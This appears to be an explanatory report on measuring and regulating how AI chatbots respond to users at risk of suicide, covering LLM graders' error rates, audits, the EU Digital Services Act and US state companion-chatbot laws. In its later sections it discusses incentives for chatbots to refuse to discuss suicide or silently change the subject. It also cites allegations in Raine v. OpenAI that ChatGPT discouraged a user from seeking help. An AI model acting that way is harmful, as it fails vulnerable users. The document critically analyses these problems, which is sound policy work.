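Most companies won't pay people to read transcripts for 2,500 hours after every update, so they use language models as graders, as Rein and colleagues did for DistressBench. Tang and colleagues note that researchers have raised concerns about the validity and reliability of these graders. They also point out that many refusal tests include no explicit reasons for their rules, so what counts as harm is vague.

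Even a fairly accurate grader can overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of the bad ones but also wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. It will flag 90 bad replies and 495 good ones, so the apparent failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

The company can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. If *r* is the reported failure rate, *c* the share of bad replies the grader catches and *f* the share of good replies it wrongly fails, the true rate is (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). Here the formula gives 1%, but if the company believed *f* was 5.5% instead of 5%, it would give 0.4%. A small error in measuring the grader can therefore be larger than the failure rate the company is trying to estimate. Having people read the 585 replies that the grader failed, plus a sample of those it passed, is safer.

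Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some. If it catches only half of them, 300 transcripts without a reported failure put the true failure rate below about 2%, not 1%. A developer can measure the grader's detection rate by adding known mistakes to good transcripts and mixing these in with the others. If the grader catches 45 of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted mistakes should include subtle ones, such as a warm reply that never asks about suicide, because a grader with the same training as the chat model may overlook the same things.

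Human graders don't provide a firm standard either. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time. Researchers often adjust for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two clinicians would agree half the time by chance, 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. An AI grader that agreed with a clinician equally often would match that clinician about as well as another clinician would, but nobody could tell from the agreement rate which of them was right when they disagreed.

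Graders agree much more when they check plain facts. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026), three licensed psychologists scored the crisis features of six AI mental health apps and reached a kappa of 0.87. They checked things like how many taps it took to reach a helpline. With only six apps, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 1, and two of the three raters had helped to design the scoring. Still, it makes sense that people agree more about whether a phone number works than about whether a reply was kind enough. An audit should report these two kinds of item separately, so that high agreement on facts doesn't make judgments about replies look more reliable than they are.

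### The company, the outsider and the court

The company can see nearly everything, including the scores, the system prompt, blocked drafts and unflagged conversations, and it decides what to publish. In its protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but it gives no threshold, number of banners or error rate. Formal monitoring for harm is also rare in research on mental health chatbots.

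An outside tester sees only what the app displays, but may notice things that the company's log doesn't record. Knysh and Pohrebniak's psychologists spent 90 to 150 minutes on each app, typing messages such as "I can't cope anymore" and trying every helpline link. The apps scored between 13.0 and 40.3 out of 65. Youper was slow to offer resources, then gave shortened web links that the testers couldn't tap or copy. One link led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another set off a browser security warning. An internal log could easily have counted each of these links as a successful referral.

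The testers used only plain statements of distress, so they couldn't measure how often the apps would react to a harmless joke or miss a veiled remark. They tested only the iPhone versions, and an update could change the results. The paper rates Flourish "Poor" with 29.3 points, although scores from 27.0 to 40.9 count as "Adequate" in its table. One of the paper's two authors works at Elomia Health, a company in the same field.

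Outside tests also rarely identify the component responsible for an error, as the ChatGPT Health banner showed. Outsiders can measure a filter's false-alarm rate on messages they write themselves, but they don't know how common such messages are in real use, so they can't calculate what share of the filter's alarms in real use are correct.

A court can demand records that outsiders never see. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged breaches of consumer protection law. Lawyers in such cases can ask for internal documents as well as chats. The record of a filter event could show the minute when the company's system detected danger in a user's chat and what it did next. But lawsuits usually begin because something went badly wrong, so their transcripts are a poor sample for estimating how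 often the chatbot fails. A regulator with the power to demand a random sample could estimate that rate much more accurately.

*Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates why a court needs the whole transcript. A log of flags and referrals would support OpenAI's count of the times ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help, but it would contain almost nothing about the messages that allegedly discouraged him from doing so.

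### The European duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store users' content, to explain why they have restricted it. If the reason is a breach of the service's terms, Article 17 requires the service to identify the term, explain how the content breaks it and tell the user how to challenge the decision. A notice that reads "This content is unavailable" would meet none of these requirements.

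It is uncertain whether this duty applies to chatbots. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category with some of the law's strictest duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But the law doesn't clearly state that a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* (2026) that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries to provide results. They add that ChatGPT also stores prompts and the customised chatbots that users create, but acknowledge that legal scholars have not reached a consensus.

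The designation may not cover the ordinary chat either. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of ChatGPT's audience there. They think the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but consider the question open. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the law might not fit generative AI very well, but applying it could still be useful.

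Even if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, the duty to justify a block applies to content the user provided. Rejecting the woman's request for a goodbye message might qualify, but blocking the model's answer might not, since the service wrote that answer. A soft refusal would be even harder to cover, because the model just writes about something else and there is no separate decision to explain. A strict duty to justify every block could therefore encourage companies to have the model quietly change the subject instead, which users have good reasons to dislike.

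The designation's other duties may be more useful. From January 2027, OpenAI must undergo independent audits and assess risks that include harm to minors and mental well-being. Approved researchers will be able to request data on these risks. If this extends to the chat, a researcher could ask for a random sample of unflagged conversations with their scores. That would be much better for finding what the filter missed than any number of explanations for blocked messages. OpenAI would have to remove details that identify people, though, which is hard with a long personal message.

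### What American states require

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve require the operator to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the others take effect in 2027.

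The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, has the most developed reporting system so far. It bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and requires them to publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be keeping count. A person harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

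The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks this could include general-purpose assistants, and sets California's law beside two newer ones:

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Methods for detecting risk | "Evidence-based" | "Evidence-based" | "Reasonable" |
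| Where the referral count appears | Report to a state office, which posts the data | Yearly public report | Operator's website and app |
| If the user is still suicidal after a referral | No specific step | Further intervention based on clinical practice | No specific step |

None of the three requires operators to report misses or false alarms. Oregon comes closest to regulating the quality of the response, because it requires operators to plan for someone who still wants to die after receiving a helpline number. Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado and Georgia also require a procedure for repeated or severe signs. Showing the same number again in a banner would probably not be enough.

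New York relies more on enforcement than on published figures. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires providers of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to show a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. Mondaq notes that individuals can't sue under this law, but the state's attorney general can. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law in October 2026. From January 2027, it bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. Levy reports that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data.

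California's newest law requires more than a count, but only from operators that allow users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor approved in September. These operators must get an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years, although companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor can see any documents reasonably necessary for the work, including records of how the operator tested its safeguards. The public gets only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. The law sets no minimum number of transcripts to grade, so an operator could pass with well-documented procedures but weak evidence that they work.

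From July 2027, SB 1119 also requires operators to keep some conversations for at least three years. An operator must do this if it has warned a parent about a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The law therefore mostly preserves conversations from cases the operator knew about. If the filter missed a child at risk and nobody told the company, the company could delete the transcript that would have revealed the miss.

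When an operator detects an imminent threat, it can either warn the parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The duty to save the conversation mentions only the warning, so an operator that always chose the crisis line might not have to save it unless it learned of serious harm. Requiring operators to save the conversation whenever they detect an imminent threat would fix this.

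### Whether counting referrals rewards notices

Referrals are much easier to count when they appear in a banner than when a model writes them into its reply. Software can count each banner as it appears, but a helpline number in the middle of a paragraph has to be found first. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they need records that can accurately tally referrals. The count under SB 243 is of "notifications", and it is unclear whether a sentence in the model's own voice qualifies, so a cautious company would add a banner.

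The count is also a poor measure of quality. In the earlier example, the filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would show banners to 11,335 users, and the one with a 0.1% rate to about 2,350. Both would reach the same 1,350 people at risk, but the worse filter would record almost five times as many referrals. Repeating the banner after every message would raise the count further, as would links that nobody could open, like Youper's.

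Companies won't necessarily aim for high counts, because SB 243 sets no target and a large number might produce unwelcome headlines about how many of their users are suicidal. The duty to refer probably influences them more, since a missed referral could lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary banner has almost no downside for the company. This encourages companies to set a low threshold, which is suitable for showing a banner but not for blocking a conversation.

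One line of SB 243 could encourage blocking. The yearly report must describe protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user." Read literally, this might include the question "Are you thinking about ending your life?", which clinicians want the chatbot to ask. The line only covers what operators must report, and the law mainly requires them to prevent harmful content and make referrals. But a nervous legal department may well decide that the safest model never discusses suicide.

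An earlier draft of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would instead have had operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought the subject up. The detection count would have helped a little, since a gap between detections and referrals would show that people were not getting help. The other count could have done damage, because a careful question about suicide would have counted the same as an encouragement to die. A California State Assembly analysis also describes regular third-party audits with a published summary. The final law dropped the audits, and SB 1119 later brought them back for services that children use.

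A more useful report would give the number of users who saw a referral, the share of referrals in a random sample that were appropriate, and the number of misses reviewers found in a sample of unflagged conversations. It would also include grades for the model's replies, the number of transcripts graded, and the grader's error rates. SB 243 doesn't allow these figures in the official report, which may contain "only" the items the law lists. A company could still publish them on its own website, where it already has to post its protocol.
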